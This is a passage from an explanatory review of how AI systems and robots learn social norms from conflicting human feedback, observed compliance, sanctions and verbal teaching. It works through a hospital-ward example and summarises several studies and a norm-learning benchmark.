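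*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard preference model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. It leaves open the question of when a learner can identify personalised rewards from sparse, noisy and conflicting comparisons.

Some methods keep a single true reward and attribute disagreement to the teachers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) gives each teacher a scale that depends on information about that teacher. Teachers with a positive scale tend to choose the better option, while those at zero or below count as non-expert or even adversarial. At the fork, the true penalty could be 10 and the lenient nurses adversarial, or it could be 0 and the strict nurses adversarial, and both explanations fit equally well. If all the nurses also take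 the shorter of two ordinary corridors, neither explanation fits, because an adversarial nurse would take the longer one. A single scale can't describe a nurse who agrees with her colleagues about everything except one norm.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and uses it to weight each comparison in training. It concedes that larger models may cope better with noise but don't eliminate systematic conflicts between annotators. Giving less weight to a distracted nurse makes sense because the mistakes are random, but that reason doesn't apply to a nurse who consistently follows a different rule.

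### Asking the teachers

Malle and colleagues propose a simulated "norm-learning game", where a robot's mistakes harm nobody. The robot would compare the feedback from all its teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification. They hope that teachers would also notice contradictions in their own norms and perhaps raise them with the community. They had not yet tested the full proposal.

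Asking could reveal that some disagreements come from different assumptions about context. If the lenient nurses meant an examination behind a drawn curtain, both groups may hold the same norms, and the table needs another row. If both groups meant the same situation, more feedback from the same people won't resolve the disagreement, and the staff have to decide on a rule.

### Inferring shared rules from compliance

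Another approach is to assume from the start that people share a set of rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, begin with a Markov game, which is an MDP with several agents. They add rules that classify each agent's behaviour as compliant or not. Each agent has its own desires but believes that everyone mostly follows the same rules. It maximises

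own reward − Σ P(rule | observations) × cost of breaking the rule

where the sum runs over the rules that its behaviour breaks. When one nurse gives up the quick route, her taste may explain it. When many people with different desires all give it up, a shared rule becomes the better explanation.

A prohibition in this model specifies actions and a result they must not have. An obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, once a river is more than 30% polluted, cleaners must clean it within 20 steps.

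The learner assumes that the others are Boltzmann-rational planners who already know the rules, and it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each rule separately. At the fork, suppose the robot initially gives a 5% probability to a rule against entering and assumes a penalty of 5 for breaking it. A nurse would take the detour 90% of the time if the rule exists and 5.8% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing one detour raises the probability of the rule to 45%, a second to 93% and a third to 99.5%.

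Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated orchard beside a river, where three experienced agents followed five norms. A newcomer with a list of 68 candidate rules became confident of most of these norms within 300 steps. They contrast this with the millions of steps that methods without a planning model need.

The newcomer also accepted many rules that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, or about four correct rules and nine false ones. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% polluted, a level the river never reached because the cleaners kept cleaning it. It also accepted overlapping versions of the same rule because it judged each one separately. It often missed the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay,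 and the newcomer took the failed attempts as evidence that the duty didn't exist.

The robot can go wrong in the split ward because it assumes that everyone shares the rules. What it concludes depends on the penalty it assumes for breaking a rule, which the method doesn't learn from the nurses. With a penalty of 5, each pair of one detour and one entry favours the rule by 1.6 to 1, so the robot eventually becomes certain of a rule that half the nurses ignore. With a penalty of 10, each pair counts against the rule by 74 to 1.

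The explicit rules are quicker to learn and easier to read than a learned reward function, and they keep norms separate from people's private desires. But the robot gets no estimate of deontic force and can't learn a rule that isn't on its list. The experiments also included no praise or punishment, so a habit that everyone kept against their own interests would look like a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions, which are both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply.

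### Watching others get into trouble

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes sanctions in its test of norm learning. A newcomer joins a simulated community, such as the customers of a café, that enforces one of 50 arbitrary norms about where to go, when to move, how to queue or who may use what. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red cross appears on them. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, then has to apply it in new episodes without further feedback.

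Claude Opus 5, the best of seven language models, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes in the layout where it had learned. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of episodes, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty was in working out the norm. The researchers also trained a standard reinforcement learner from scratch for each norm, over a million steps, with a penalty for each sanction. It succeeded in 8.0% or 12.7% of episodes, depending on the type of neural network.

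The language models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly anything from compliance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol held the false belief that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another group. It observed other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but revised the belief only after a sanction for one of its own moves. A hospital robot that learned this way might have to walk in on a patient before it learned the rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, by contrast, infers too much from what others do. Its problem was also easier, because its list of possible rules included the correct ones.

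### Learning from what people say

People can state norms directly, and their wording often shows whether they mean what is common or what is right. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) records these separately, as prevalence and evaluation. "People rarely eat on the bus" is evidence about prevalence, which ranges from "never" to "continuously", while "You should not eat on the bus" is evidence about evaluation, which can be obligatory, optional or impermissible.

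The examples below show why a robot needs both:

| Behaviour | How common | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Walking in on an examination | rare | impermissible |
| Cutting through the storeroom | rare | optional |
| Cheating | common | impermissible |
| Putting milk in coffee | common | optional |

A robot that learned only how common each behaviour is could not tell the first from the second, or the third from the fourth. The cheating example comes from Olson and Forbus. They object to Malle and colleagues' requirement that people also follow a norm, because people often break rules that they demand others keep.

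To combine statements, they use Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability in which a learner can leave part of its belief unassigned. Each statement puts 0.9 on what the speaker said and leaves 0.1 unassigned. Suppose one nurse says "you must not enter" and another says "you may enter". The rule of combination multiplies the assignments:

- Both statements hold: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is a contradiction
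- Only "impermissible" has support: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- Only "optional" has support: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- Neither has support: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The learner discards the contradiction and divides the remaining weights by their sum, 0.19. This leaves 0.47 on "impermissible", 0.47 on "optional" and 0.05 unassigned. Unlike a penalty of 5, this result shows that the evidence conflicts.

On a large ward, the learner can become too confident. If ten nurses say each thing, its belief in each is almost exactly 0.5. If an eleventh then says "you must not enter", its belief in "impermissible" jumps to 0.91, above the 0.9 threshold at which Olson and Forbus's system accepts a norm. The learner treats each statement as independent evidence about a single fact, so a majority of 11 to 10 makes it almost as confident as agreement would. The robot would do better to record what share of the staff holds each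 view.

Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that expressed norms and 135 that didn't. It recognised every sentence that expressed a norm and wrongly found norms in four that didn't. It also correctly answered all 47 questions about evaluation and all 47 about prevalence. The questions covered only what the sentences had taught it, so the test shows that the system can extract and combine statements, but not whether it can apply norms in new situations.

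Testimony can reveal a norm about a place that nobody enters, which demonstrations can't easily do, and the robot doesn't have to break the norm first. But the system treats "should" and "must" alike, so it doesn't learn how strong the norm is and can't weigh it against an urgent delivery. The graded terms that Malle and colleagues studied, such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden", could restore some of that information.

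### Norms that change

When scores of 0 and −10 come from the same ward, the nurses may disagree, or the norm may have changed. A robot can tell the two cases apart only if it records who gave each score and when. If every nurse moved from −10 to 0 in March, the ward has probably dropped the norm.

A robot that averages all its scores adapts slowly when a norm changes. Suppose it has 100 scores of −5 for entering, each given for the immediate reward, and the staff then drop the norm and score entering at 0. The robot needs 80 new scores before its estimate of c falls below 2.79. If it multiplies the weight of all earlier scores by 0.95 whenever a new one arrives, it needs only 12. But its estimate is noisier, because it rests on the equivalent of a few dozen scores, however many the robot has received. The robot should apply this discount separately for each norm, or frequent scores about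 corridors would make it forget a rule about fire alarms.

Prohibitions raise a harder problem, because an obedient robot never enters the room and so never receives the new scores. It has to notice that colleagues now walk in, or ask whether the rule still applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes methods for agents to adjust to drifting norms step by step, without relearning everything. NormGym doesn't test adapting to drift, since its norms stay fixed.

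Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated a community of six agents, replacing each one that died with a newcomer who knew none of the norms. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because newcomers could learn it from everyone. The community forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each obligation applied to one role, so a newcomer often had just one other agent to learn from. The agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps, and often abandoned a long task halfway through.

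In a final experiment, three learners started without any norms and watched one another comply with rules that each was only trying out. They converged on shared norms, many of which served no purpose. Robots that learn from each other in the same hospital might do the same, each taking the others' caution as evidence of a rule that no staff member holds.
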